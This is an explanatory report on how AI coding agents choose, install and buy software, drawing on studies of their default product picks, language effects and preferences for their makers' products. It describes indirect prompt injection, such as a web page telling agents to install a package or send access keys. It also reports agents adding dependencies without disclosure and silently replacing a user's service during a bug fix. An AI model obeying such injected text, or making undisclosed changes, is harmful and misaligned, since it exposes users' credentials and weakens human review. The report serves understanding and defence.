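# How AI agents choose and buy software, and why they are open to prompt injection

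## How people and AI agents choose software

Developers build most new software out of software that already exists. A team making a web application rarely writes its own database or credit card payment system. It uses existing ones, sometimes for free and sometimes for a monthly fee. Anything a team chooses this way is a product, such as a database, a library of ready-made code, a hosting service, or a payment API (an interface through which one program uses another). Many products come as packages, which are units of reusable code that developers install from a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package that a project relies on is called a dependency, and it exposes the project to its bugs and security holes.

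Until recently, people made nearly all decisions about which software to use, but coding agents now make some of them. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read a codebase, run commands, search the web and change files. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. According to *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), when a developer asks for a database and leaves the rest to the agent, it installs the packages, writes the code that connects to them and commits the result to the project.

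Agents do not choose new software every time they work on a project. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by agents. The agent's code used a library in 29.5% of them, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. In an established project, then, an agent mostly uses what the team already has. Agents probably choose new software early in a new project, or when someone asks for a feature the project lacks, such as a login page.

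### How people choose

Tanzil, Uddin and Barcomb (2024), in *How do people decide?*, interviewed 24 software professionals and found five steps in choosing a library: search, compare, review, integrate and maintain. Developers often start their search by asking people. One interviewee turns to Google only if colleagues have no answer. Developers then compare candidates, relying heavily on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. During review, the team discusses the choice, and in some companies specialists check the library's security and licence. Developers integrate the library in a small trial version first, then use it more widely. They maintain it by upgrading it for as long as the project lasts, and replace it if its maintainers abandon it.

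Many choices skip some of this. In a common pattern that Tanzil and colleagues call "Just Do It", a developer under a deadline asks someone they know, takes whatever is familiar and easy to install, and leaves out the review. In regulated companies, by contrast, experts must approve a library before anyone uses it. One interviewee's company had become wary after a licensing problem forced it to replace half its libraries.

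People choose software on less technical grounds than one might expect. In *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 practitioners, then asked 115 others how strongly 26 factors affect their choice. Maturity and stability had a high influence for 62%, ease of use for 55%, documentation for 51%, the licence for 45% and security for 39%. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees also said that the development team's opinion matters, and one said that decisions rest more on emotions. Security matters more as a reason to reject software. When Stack Overflow asked developers why they reject a technology, security or privacy concerns came first, ahead of price and better alternatives.

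*A Survey for What Developers Require in AI-powered Tools* (Jaberzadeh Ansari and Barcomb, 2025) asked 99 practitioners and researchers where they get their information. Eighty used search engines or generative AI (the survey offered these as a single answer), 70 used code and package repositories, 60 asked colleagues or went to meetups, and 46 read official documentation or vendors' websites. Of the 53 who described their process, 44 relied on ad hoc, manual methods. Time pressure was the most common explanation for bad choices. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, so the exact shares mean little, but the two interview studies also found a hurried, informal process.

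More people get involved when a product is expensive. The research firm Forrester (2026) reports that a typical business purchase involves 13 stakeholders inside the company and nine influencers outside it, and that more than 60% of buyers try a product before they commit. For its *2026 Buyer Behavior Report* (2026), the software review site G2 surveyed 1,038 business software buyers. Asked what causes the most delay after they have picked a vendor, 39% named the IT security review and 32% named budget approval. Nearly half said that their chief financial officer had reversed an approved purchase within the past year. In *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, the head of the compliance company Drata told Shao (2026) that a single security review can involve 50 to 60 requirements and, when done by hand, weeks of emails and questionnaires.

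A developer who installs a free package may meet none of these checks. That was true before agents existed.

### How an agent buys a login service

Suppose a product manager asks a coding agent to build a web app where customers can sign in and see their orders. Shao reports a similar example from Matt Yanchyshyn, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Many companies get their login page from an outside vendor such as Okta, and the manager may not know which vendor to choose.

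The agent's model works from its context, which is all the text it reads at one time: instructions, the request, files, web pages and the results of its own actions. Before the manager types anything, the context holds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the agent's maker. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, examined the system prompts of Claude Code and Codex and found no preference for any framework. Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction to use the libraries that the project already has. A new project has none, and Ong thinks the model then chooses based on what it learned in training.

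The manager's request comes next. It describes a function and names no vendor.

The agent then reads the codebase, which contains text from the company's developers, earlier agent sessions, and the people who wrote any template the team started from. It may also contain a rule file, which tells coding agents how to work in that project. Codex and Cursor read one called AGENTS.md and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, according to poojithamarreddy in *The Agentic Coding Tool Wars*. If a colleague has written "use Okta for sign-in" in that file, the agent will probably choose Okta without searching further.

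The agent may also load a skill, which is a file of instructions, often downloaded, for a particular kind of task. For example, the description of SkillsCat's *Authentication Patterns Skill* recommends it for "choosing auth providers" and names NextAuth, Clerk and Supabase Auth. Whoever wrote the file doesn't work for the manager or, as far as the file shows, for a vendor, but an agent that loads it starts with those three names.

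When no one has told an agent which product to use, it either recalls one or looks for one. The preference a model has from training alone is called its prior. Recall adds no new text to the context, because it draws on text the model was trained on months earlier, including public code, tutorials and forum answers by a very large number of people. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor differ in how often they search the web before choosing, according to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a vendor's summary of a study by the marketing firm Armature.

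People and AI agents searching for login services both find many pages written by vendors. Clerk's *Next.js Authentication Guide 2026* (2026) compares eight services, including Auth0, Okta, Amazon Cognito and Clerk's own. The first part of the guide shows how to build a login with Clerk. Another Clerk page, *The Complete Guide to Auth Tools for Next.js Apps*, contrasts "Minutes with Clerk" with weeks for custom code.

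Vendors write some text mainly for machines. One example is llms.txt, a proposed website file that lists or summarises the site's content for language models. Vendors can also connect to agents directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. A tool is a function the agent can call while it works, for instance to search a vendor's documentation or create a user database. The tool's provider writes a description of it, and the model uses that description to decide whether to call the tool.

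The agent may then make a shortlist, which can be a few lines in the model's working text that nobody else may ever see, or it may go straight to a decision. Researchers who test agents record the primary pick, the one product that the agent recommends or installs in a session. Sometimes the agent doesn't pick a vendor. In tests by the research firm Amplifying, Claude Code's most common choice for login was to write the code itself.

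After choosing a vendor, the agent might run a command that fetches the vendor's package from npm, then read the installation messages, the package's instructions and any errors. The package's developers wrote most of that text. Installing the package may also install others, whose developers neither the manager nor the agent has considered.

The next step is provisioning, which means creating an account, a working instance of the service, and the access keys that let the app use it. For this, the agent reads the vendor's set-up guide and the replies from the vendor's servers. For payment, it reads the vendor's prices and terms, and any budget and spending rules the company has written. Yanchyshyn thinks the agent should be able to start a free trial, and perhaps pay for one month, without waiting for approval.

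By this point, most of the people whose text is in the model's context are strangers to the manager, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its user or operator did not give. In the direct form, someone types the text to the model. For example, a visitor might tell a shop's chatbot that the shop's rules no longer apply and that it should issue a refund.

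In the indirect form, the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page, a package's instructions or a tool description. The manager asks an honest question about login services, and a page in the search results contains an instruction for AI agents to install a certain package or send the access keys to a certain address. The manager never sees the instruction, but the model may follow it because of how language models process their context.

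### Four degrees of delegation

The harm a bad choice can do depends on what the agent may do without a person. An agent that may only *recommend* names a login service, and a person does the rest. One that may *install* adds the package and writes the code that uses it. One that may *provision* opens the account and holds the access keys. One that may *pay* spends the company's money, usually up to a limit. The agent that pays may be the coding agent itself or a separate procurement agent, which finds, compares or buys products for an organisation under that organisation's rules.

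Most business buyers want agents to go no further than recommending software. In G2's survey, 21% would limit agents to research, and 47% would take recommendations but leave every final decision to people. Only 9% were comfortable with agents that buy within approved guardrails, and 2% with purchases that nobody approves in advance. When asked a narrower question, 31% said they would let an agent handle purchases from vendors the company has already approved. G2's categories leave out installing free packages, which is the step that matters most for coding agents. Installing a free package does not look like a purchase, so a company can forbid its agents to buy anything and still have them choosing its dependencies every day.

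A machine customer is a program that chooses or buys on behalf of a person or an organisation. The term comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Its analyst Don Scheibenreif has led its work on the subject since 2015, according to Gartner's *Machine Customers Are a Trillion-Dollar Opportunity*. Gartner originally used the word "things" rather than "machines". Its first research note on the subject, which was about internet-connected devices, was titled *Internet of Things Scenario: When Things Become Customers*, according to Crofts in *When Things Become Customers v2.0*.

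In its announcement of the book *When Machines Become Customers*, Gartner (2023) defined a machine customer as a "non-human economic actor" that pays for the goods or services it gets. This is narrower than the usage above because it excludes agents that install something free. The book describes three phases. "Bound" customers reorder supplies within one company's system, like a printer that orders its own ink. "Adaptable" customers make their own choices in selected tasks under rules that people set, and "autonomous" customers have a lot of discretion. A coding agent with a budget and a list of rules fits the "adaptable" phase best.

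Scheibenreif also said that machines decide by rules and without emotion, and that nobody can influence them by wining and dining them. This is plainly true of a printer, but a language model reads sales copy, which can influence its choice.

### The two processes side by side

| | A person or company | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Minutes for a familiar free library; weeks or months where security, legal and budget reviews apply | Usually minutes, within the session that writes the code |
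| Sources used | Colleagues, search engines, chatbots, repositories, documentation, trials | Training, the codebase, rule files, skills, and any pages or tools it consults |
| Memory of past vendors | The team's own good and bad experiences | Whatever training left behind, plus any notes in files it reads |
| Accountability | The developer, and whoever approved the choice | The person who set the task or accepted the change |
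| People who look | One for a quick fix; for a company purchase, 13 inside and nine outside by Forrester's count | Often one, after the installation |

Taken alone, the slow entries in the left column make people look more careful than they are. A developer in a "Just Do It" mood behaves much like a coding agent, and the agent may well read more documentation.

People and agents differ more clearly in what they remember. Larios Vargas and colleagues point out that a library with good documentation and an active community can still be the wrong choice for a team that has had a bad experience with it. People often remember such experiences without writing them down. An agent can therefore recommend the login vendor whose outage ruined the company's last product launch, unless someone has recorded the outage where the agent will read it.

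Accountability depends on somebody noticing the choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment on these decisions, notes that agents add dependencies without explicit instruction. When agents don't disclose these dependencies, they undermine the human oversight that security and compliance reviews depend on. A reviewer who checks only that the login page works will miss the undisclosed dependency.

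*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes from agents' and people's pull requests. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, and such a version can pass every functional test. The overall effect on security was negative for agents (−98) and positive for people (+1,316). Part of that gap may come from the kind of work each group gets, since people often upgrade a package specifically to fix a vulnerability.

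Agents also change what people look for when choosing software themselves. SEP's *We’re Picking Tools for a Different Developer Now* describes a team that preferred Maestro to the older Appium for testing a mobile app's interface, because Maestro was lighter and easier to set up. When the team had an agent write the tests, the agent kept making things up because Maestro's documentation was too thin for the model to work from. Appium's difficult set-up, which had put people off, would probably have been little trouble for the agent. This is one team's experience, and SEP advises using suitability for agents as a tie-breaker between products that both do the job. But teams that follow this advice will lean towards products already well covered in models' training data.

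## What coding agents pick when nobody names a product

An agent's own preferences matter most when a developer asks for a function, such as payments or a login page, without naming a product. Most of the published tests of this situation come from Amplifying, which sells software vendors data on how often agents choose their products and advice on raising that number, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

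### The default choices

Ong and Vikati ran Amplifying's first test in February 2026. They gave Claude Code four new projects: a web app built on the Next.js framework, an app that runs entirely in the browser, a Python data service and a command-line program. They wrote 100 prompts, five for each of 20 product categories, and used the ones that suited each project. No prompt named a product. A typical one was "add user authentication". The researchers reset the project between prompts. Three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) each answered each project's prompts three times, which produced 2,430 responses.

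A separate Claude Code process then read each response and extracted the primary pick. It found a pick in 2,073 responses and none in the other 357. In more than half of those 357, Claude Code had asked a question or requested permission to continue, and no one was there to answer. Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand and found about 85% correct. A 15% error rate is too small to overturn a lead as large as Stripe's in payments, but it could change the winner in a close category. Claude may also misread its own answers in a consistent direction.

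In June 2026, Amplifying ran the same prompts on two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The table compares the pooled February results with Fable 5's, which come from Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*. "Custom code" means the agent wrote the feature itself.

| Category | February, three models | June, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions 94% | GitHub Actions 100% |
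| Payments | Stripe 91% | Stripe 100% |
| Ready-made interface parts | shadcn/ui 90% | shadcn/ui 52% |
| Hosting | Vercel 77% | Vercel 50% |
| Managing data within a web page | Zustand 65% | TanStack Query 53% |
| Error tracking and monitoring | Sentry 63% | Sentry 47% |
| Sending email | Resend 63% | Resend 52% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL 58% | PostgreSQL 53% |
| Caching (keeping results for reuse) | Redis 42% | Custom code 57% |
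| Login | Custom code 48% | Custom code 64% |
| Feature flags (switches that turn features on for some users) | Custom code 69% | Custom code 71% |

A coding agent can be familiar with a well-known product and still never pick it. In February Claude Code mentioned Redux, a popular library for managing data in web apps, 23 times but never picked it. It also never picked MongoDB as a database or a traditional cloud provider for hosting. Netlify, another hosting company, was its second choice 67 times but never its first.

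The picks are fairly stable. Three runs of the same prompt, with the same model and project, all gave the same product 73% of the time. Rewording the request changed the answer about as often as repeating it did. On average, about four of a category's five phrasings led to the same top pick. In payments and databases, all five did, while caching and file storage were much less predictable.

Newer models also favoured newer products. To connect a Next.js app to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma (2019) in 79% of its picks and Drizzle (2022) in the rest, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 always chose Celery and Opus 4.6 never did. Ong and Vikati attribute this to more recent training data. But Amplifying's later report lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three February models, so a later cutoff cannot explain the difference, though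 the mix of training data or later fine-tuning might.

### How the existing project steers the choice

The project affects the agent's pick more than the wording of the request does. In February, Claude Code chose Vercel to host both JavaScript web apps every time, but chose Railway in 82% of its picks for the Python service. For login, it used NextAuth.js, a library made for Next.js, in 91% of the Next.js picks, and wrote its own code for the Python service every time. With Fable 5, the top pick differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories.

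Some of these differences are circular, as Ong and Vikati acknowledge, because an agent working in a project built on FastAPI, a Python framework, will use FastAPI for the next piece of the API. Other differences have technical reasons. Fable 5 chose the email service Resend in 86% of its Next.js picks, but in 60% of its Python picks it wrote code that sends mail directly. Amplifying explains that the serverless hosting typical of Next.js apps cannot hold open the connection that direct mail needs, whereas a Python server can.

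When a project's framework has a standard library for a task, agents can also choose it over the custom code they usually write. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to add user permissions to five projects. Custom code was the most common choice in four of them. In the fifth, built with Ruby on Rails, both agents chose Pundit, a library made for Rails, in at least 73% of responses.

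This means a team's first decision in a project influences many of the later ones. A team that picks Next.js, for example, is likely to end up with Vercel and Resend too.

### Building instead of buying

Custom code was the most common pick in February, with 252 of the 2,073 picks (12%). That total spans 12 categories, so it does not mean that agents chose custom code over Stripe for payments. Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of these cases by hand and found that about 80% were real attempts to build the feature from scratch. The rest were ambiguous, so the true share is probably nearer 10%.

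For feature flags, Claude Code typically wrote a configuration file and code to read it, where a company might otherwise pay for a service such as LaunchDarkly. For login in the Python service, it wrote the code that checks passwords and issues tokens. The agent also worked longer when it built things. Login requests took 245 seconds on average, compared with 32 for hosting requests.

The newer models chose custom code more often, in 21.4% of picks for Fable 5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, against 11% to 13.7% for the three February models. The February report's figures for those three were lower, at 9.5% to 11.4%, because it divided by all responses, including those without a pick. Caching changed most, with Sonnet 4.5 never writing its own cache and Fable 5 doing so in 57% of cases.

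Amplifying says this trend also holds within individual categories. It does for caching and for monitoring, where the custom share rose from 12% to 42%. But the share barely changed for email, from 32% with Sonnet 4.5 to 34% with Fable 5, and rose only slightly for feature flags, from 66% to 71%. The test also can't isolate the model as the cause, because Claude Code itself is updated separately. Its version number had already moved from 2.1.39 to 2.1.78 between Amplifying's February and March studies.

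Agents build a lot of software themselves instead of choosing a product, and for caching this is often not a problem. In one response, Fable 5 explained that an in-memory cache suited an app running as a single process, and it left a simple way to switch to Redis later. An engineer could defend that decision. Fable 5 included a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement with all 16 of its custom caches, and across all categories it named a product to move to for about a third of its custom builds (53 of 163).

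Login is more worrying, because in the browser-only app Fable 5 usually stored the login data in the user's own browser. Users can edit anything stored there, so such a login may be enough for a demonstration but cannot protect real customer records.

The test conditions make agents more likely to build features themselves. The projects are new and have no database, no accounts with outside services and no users, so there is little for a service to do. In one response, Fable 5 wrote its own login because Supabase, an online database and login service, needs an account and access keys that only the user can create. That obstacle would not arise at a company that already has a Supabase account.

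Whether an agent can talk to a developer also affects what it picks. *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026), by the marketing firm Armature, reports that agents built nearly everything in-house when told to implement a feature without asking questions. An agent that cannot get permission to use an outside service has a reason to avoid one. Armature therefore added a simulated developer, played by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, who let the agent study the code and make a recommendation, then told it to go ahead. The lack of a developer to consult does not fully explain the preference for building, because even with one, Claude Code built in-house in 19% of applicable sessions, and Codex and Cursor in about 10%, according to Pinggy.

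It is less clear whether Claude Code builds more than Codex. The two were close in Ong's test in March, with custom code making up 33% of Claude Code's picks and 28% of Codex's. Ong counted a response as custom code whenever the agent wrote working code for the feature, even if it also mentioned products. Ong also tested categories where custom code is a natural choice, such as user permissions and limits on how often someone can call an API.

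### Three agents, three answers

Armature tested a wider range of projects than Amplifying. It analysed thousands of public GitHub repositories to learn which languages, frameworks and services real projects use. It then had coding agents write 75 repositories that matched those patterns, with invented company names and histories, and removed existing services from copies of them so that the agent being tested would have something to choose. It used 1,163 prompt variations, written in the voices of four kinds of user. For example, a "vibe-coder" describes only a symptom, such as an app that forgets its data, while an engineer at a large company includes compliance and procurement rules.

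A second Gemini 3.7 Flash instance identified the agent's pick by reading the conversation and the code the agent had changed. The code changes are better evidence than the text of an answer, because an agent may recommend one product and install another.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same product in only 42% of the cells Armature compared. Pinggy interprets a cell as one task given to all three agents. For an app that talks to users by voice, for example, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor chose Vapi.

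Some of the disagreement is chance, since an agent does not always repeat its own answer. In Amplifying's February test, three runs of the same model all agreed 73% of the time, so three identical agents would have agreed about that often in that test. The comparison is rough because Armature used different prompts, but its 42% is low enough to suggest real differences between the agents.

Those differences start with how the agents use the web. Codex searched it in 94% of sessions, Cursor based its decision on it in two-thirds, and Claude Code searched it in about 30%. Nine in ten Codex searches used operators that limit the results, for example to a single vendor's website. When Claude Code did search, it read three times as many pages as Codex. It also searched in about 80% of sessions about sandboxes (isolated places to run code), a newer kind of product that its training covers less.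 So Codex can come across a vendor's web pages during almost any choice, while Claude Code usually does so only when it learned little about the products in training.

The main weakness of Armature's study is that it published only 5,292 of its 16,893 sessions, covering 51 of the 75 codebases. The judge reasonably rejected sessions where the project had already settled the choice or the agent had not really chosen anything. But Armature says it kept the sessions it considered "valid and ready to be published" and may release others later, so some of the 11,601 missing sessions may be valid. Nobody can say which way they would move the results. The simulated developer also always accepted the agent's first choice or asked it to choose, while real developers sometimes reject its choice.

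Armature also has a commercial interest, which it discloses at the top of its article. It sells "growth services" to makers of developer products and describes the study as part of its work on influencing what agents choose, so it benefits if agents' choices look important and open to influence. But it published the full session records, including the prompts and the code, so others can check individual picks.

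### What counts as a pick

The studies sometimes report different winners for the same category because they count different things. Amplifying's database winner was PostgreSQL, free software that anyone can run. Armature's was Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL, with 66% of picks according to Pinggy. In Amplifying's Fable 5 test, the agent never picked Neon as the database, but a third of its answers included Neon as a place to run PostgreSQL. The agents in the two tests may have been giving much the same advice.

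These decisions can be close. In one of Ong and Vikati's examples, Claude Code was asked for a database and recommended PostgreSQL together with Drizzle. The extraction recorded Drizzle as the pick, in the category of libraries for working with databases.

In the March study, Ong first extracted picks with a pattern-matching program that seemed about 90% accurate in spot checks, then reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand and corrected 224 of them, about 15%. The spot checks had overstated the program's accuracy, which is a reason to treat February's figure of 85% with some caution.

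The studies agree well where a category has one obvious kind of answer. Agents picked Stripe for nine in ten payment choices in Armature's test, about the same share as in Amplifying's February test. The two firms compete and used different projects, prompts and judges, so Stripe's lead is very unlikely to come from either firm's method.

### Prices and bundles

Armature's session records also give agents' stated reasons for rejecting products, and several concern what a pricing plan includes more than the product's quality. Pinggy reports that agents rejected Supabase in some sessions because its price included "too many unnecessary BaaS features". BaaS, or backend as a service, means a database, login and file storage sold together. Agents often chose the email service Postmark over its rival Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan had "1-day retention", meaning it keeps message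 records for only one day.

Bundling does not always hurt a product's chances. Fable 5 chose PostHog for feature flags in 27% of picks and never chose the specialist, LaunchDarkly, which it had room to recommend as an alternative 12 times. It cited PostHog's generous free plan and its built-in analytics and session recordings. Supabase won the database category in the browser-only app, which has no server and can use the whole bundle. Agents may be judging whether the project needs the extra features, as a careful buyer would.

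These are only the reasons agents gave, and a model can write a sensible explanation for a choice it would have made anyway. Showing that a price or a free plan affects the choice requires an experiment that changes only that factor.

How often coding agents mention a product is a poor guide to how often they choose it. PayPal came up in 139 of Armature's sessions, and agents chose it in none of them. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, came up in 194 and was chosen in four.

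### The language of the request

In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested whether agents give the same advice in English and Chinese. They asked 60 questions in each language, covering 12 categories chosen because Chinese companies offer a serious alternative. Three agents answered, each running a model from its own maker: Claude Code with Sonnet 5, Moonshot's Kimi Code with Kimi K3, and Z.ai's ZCode with GLM-5.2. All connections came from the United States, and no prompt mentioned China.

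On English prompts, the Chinese models recommended almost the same products as Claude. Vendors that mainly serve mainland China got 0.7% of Claude's picks, 0.9% of Kimi's and 1.8% of GLM's. Each pair of models agreed on 59% to 63% of the prompts, and all three agreed on 47%, close to Armature's 42% for a different set of agents.

In Chinese, those vendors' shares rose to 20% for Claude, 26% for Kimi and 31% for GLM. Claude changed its top pick in 30% of the paired answers, Kimi in 47% and GLM in 61%. Some of those changes are again chance, since Claude's top pick changed 21% of the time, Kimi's 30% and GLM's 35% when Ong and Vikati repeated the test. Subtracting these repeat-test rates leaves a language effect of roughly 10 points for Claude, 18 for Kimi and 26 for GLM.

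The change was largest where Western products work badly in China. More than half of all three models' Chinese-language picks for text messages and push notifications were Chinese services. The reason they gave was that Google's notification service does not reach Android phones there. For search software, no model picked a Chinese vendor. The models seem to treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the app may have users in China. Kimi and GLM gave separate advice for the domestic and overseas markets in more than half of their Chinese answers.

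This is good advice for a developer in Shanghai whose customers live nearby, but it may lead one who writes in Chinese and sells only to Europe to the wrong supplier. Either developer can avoid a mismatch by telling the agent where their customers are.

Each category has only 10 to 30 responses per model and language, so the overall shift is more reliable than any single category's percentage. The classification of answers looks sound. Ong and Vikati had two people or systems independently classify 60 responses, and the two agreed on the pick in 59.

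### Products from the agent's own maker

One of the 12 categories was which company's language model an app should use. Claude Code chose Anthropic, its own maker, in all 60 of its responses, in both languages. In English, the Chinese agents Kimi and GLM never named their own makers, and Kimi's most common answer was Anthropic's Claude, at 57%. In Chinese, Kimi named its own maker in 57% of answers and GLM in 48%, but both recommended another Chinese company, DeepSeek, more often.

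Claude Code's result is the strongest evidence of an agent favouring its maker, because it has no exceptions. However, it reflects the whole product, not just the model, because each agent ran with its maker's own system prompt. Ong and Vikati could not see these prompts in this test, and Claude Code's may make Anthropic the obvious answer to a question about language models.

Ong's March study looked at two companies that AI developers had bought. OpenAI owns Statsig, which sells feature flags. Codex made Statsig its primary pick in 27% of 75 responses, and Claude Code never did, though it mentioned Statsig in 28%. Anthropic owns Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of 30 responses and Codex in 13%. (The July study gives Codex's figure for Bun as 2%, without explaining the difference.)

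Ong says the data cannot show that ownership caused these gaps, and large differences between agents evidently arise without it. Codex picked Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code close to users, in 49% of responses, against 9% for Claude Code. OpenAI does not own Cloudflare, yet this 40-point gap is larger than the one for Statsig.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, according to Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), a slide version of the study. The training data of Opus 4.6, the model in the test, ends in August 2025, so the model did not learn its preference for Bun from text about the purchase. Anthropic could have introduced the preference during later fine-tuning, but Claude may equally have favoured Bun before Anthropic owned it.

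A third kind of agent comes with a place to run the apps it builds. Amplifying found in a more recent benchmark that Dots, an OpenAI agent, defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds an app and does not use separate services from other companies. OpenAI designed the product around that platform. Users can see this arrangement, whereas a model's tendency to recommend certain products is hard to notice from a single answer.

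Whatever the cause, a developer who asks Claude Code which language model to use should expect it to recommend one of Anthropic's, and has good reason to check another source as well.

### What agents do in real projects

All of these tests ask an agent to choose something, which agents rarely have to do in everyday work. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 1.3% of agents' pull requests. They also found that the agents' code used 3,988 different external libraries, and that the 2,128 dependencies agents added included 1,119 distinct ones. They conclude that agents working within a whole project do not keep returning to a small set of favourites.

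This is compatible with a test in which one product wins 94% of the time, because the two results measure different things. Amplifying measures how often agents pick the same product when the need is fixed, for example a payment service. Twist and Zhang count libraries across 1,832 repositories with thousands of different needs. If every agent always chose the same library for each of a thousand jobs, such as drawing charts or handling dates, the pull requests would still contain a thousand libraries. To test for favourites, one would have to sort the libraries by function and check how often agents choose each one over its direct rivals.

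The people who own the projects also account for some of the variety. The repositories Twist and Zhang studied had at least 100 stars on GitHub, so most were probably established projects whose developers had already chosen many of the libraries. Much of the variety in new dependencies came from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects. Pull requests that added dependencies added six on average.

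Many of the products in Amplifying's and Armature's tests would never appear in Twist and Zhang's count, because a company can start paying for Vercel or switch on GitHub Actions without adding a package to the dependency list that the researchers examined. Their data also date from November 2025 or earlier, before the newer models that build more of their own code.

An agent is most free to use its defaults in small new projects, which a dataset of popular repositories mostly leaves out. None of these studies can therefore be used to estimate how many product choices agents make across all software.

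Twist and Zhang offer a less flattering explanation for the low 1.3% figure. Agents often have trouble installing packages and resolving conflicts between them, so they may avoid adding new ones. If so, agents will add more packages as they get better at installing them. The packages they did add were mostly testing and development tools, such as pytest, which carry less risk than customer-facing code.

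### How the picks compare with what people use

None of these studies gave the same requests to human developers, so none directly compares agents' choices with people's. Ong and Vikati warn that their percentages are not market shares or ratings of quality. The two researchers also cannot tell whether Claude Code recommends a product because it is good or because the training data mention it often.

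Agents differ most clearly from human developers in the products they leave out. Redux, Express (a framework for web servers) and Jest (a testing library) are popular with JavaScript developers. In February, agents never picked Redux or Express, and Jest got 4% of testing picks while its newer rival Vitest got 59%. Many existing applications use the older products, so an agent's choices for a new project will look unlike the average company's software. They might look more like what an experienced developer would choose for a new project today, but only a test with people could show that.

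Agents in Twist and Zhang's data mostly worked with libraries already in the project, so the data indirectly show what teams use. Vitest, TanStack Query and Drizzle were among the most common libraries in the JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, and all three also did well in Amplifying's tests. In Python, pytest and FastAPI were near the top. The agents' favourites are therefore also used outside artificial test projects.

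That evidence is biased towards newer products for two reasons. Teams that let agents write pull requests in 2025 were early adopters, and probably quicker than most to take up new libraries. The method also undercounts Jest, because Jest's test functions work without an import line and Vitest's normally need one.

Twist and Zhang also contrast agents with people, who commonly add a package to avoid rewriting something that exists. Agents in their data seldom did, and the newest models in Amplifying's study wrote more of their own code than older ones. Writing a small feature used to take a developer an afternoon, which made a free package or a cheap subscription attractive. An agent can write it in minutes, so the same package has to offer more to be worth adding. The company still has to maintain the code afterwards, and no study here followed a project long enough to measure how much work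 that takes.

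## Why equivalent products get unequal shares

Counting how often models pick a product can't show why they pick it. Researchers have learned more by giving models several options that do the same job and changing one detail at a time. They have found that a model's choice can depend on its prior preferences, an option's position in the list, and the wording of the option's description.

In many of these experiments, a model chooses a tool to call instead of a product for a project. For example, it has to call one of five functions that each report the weather. That is a smaller decision than choosing a database and easier to reverse, but each tool may come from a different company that charges for every call.

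### The prior from training

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Hand* that one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free library, to recognise spoken commands. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service for which the team had no budget. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

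To see how common this was, they built 17,014 prompts for 30 kinds of task that need an outside service or library, such as sending email or hosting a website. Some prompts asked for new Python code. The others contained code that already used a service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused lines. Seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave 591,083 usable responses.

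For new code, the researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets the same number of uses and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly all of them. The median was 0.80, and the seven models' averages ranged only from 0.77 to 0.82. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs. Google was the most common provider in 27% to 43% of the jobs, depending on the model, but it has a product for 28 of the 30 jobs, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 jobs where all three compete, most models favoured Amazon and rarely favoured Microsoft.

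Two features of the design probably push these figures up. The index counts every provider that appeared in a job's responses, so many rarely used providers can raise it. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which favors providers that are easy to reach from free code. In the Dragonfly incident, for example, Gemini's code reached Google through a free Python library.

When the prompt already contained a service, the models replaced it with another provider's in 11,582 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Replacements were rare (0.3%) when the model only had to add tests or a feature, and most common when it had to translate or debug code. Some of the translation cases may be legitimate, because a Python library doesn't always have a Java version. Replacing a service is harder to defend when the user asked for a bug fix. The models replaced Microsoft's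 services most often, and Google's services were the most common replacements. Of the people shown such responses, 87% did not notice the change.

Instructions helped only if they were specific. On a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include many that trigger replacements, the models replaced the service about 30% of the time. Telling them to use the service in the code cut this to about 10%. Telling them to be fair and objective raised it to about 44%.

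In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated mentions in training text are one possible source of the prior. They took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it further on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text that kept mentioning one API for identifying languages. Before this training, the model gave that API 0.6% of its calls among five equivalent APIs. The share rose to 12.2% after a third of the text and 12.8% after all of it. Repeated mentions therefore raise a product's share, but the API still got less than the 20% that an even split would have given it, so something else was also holding it back.

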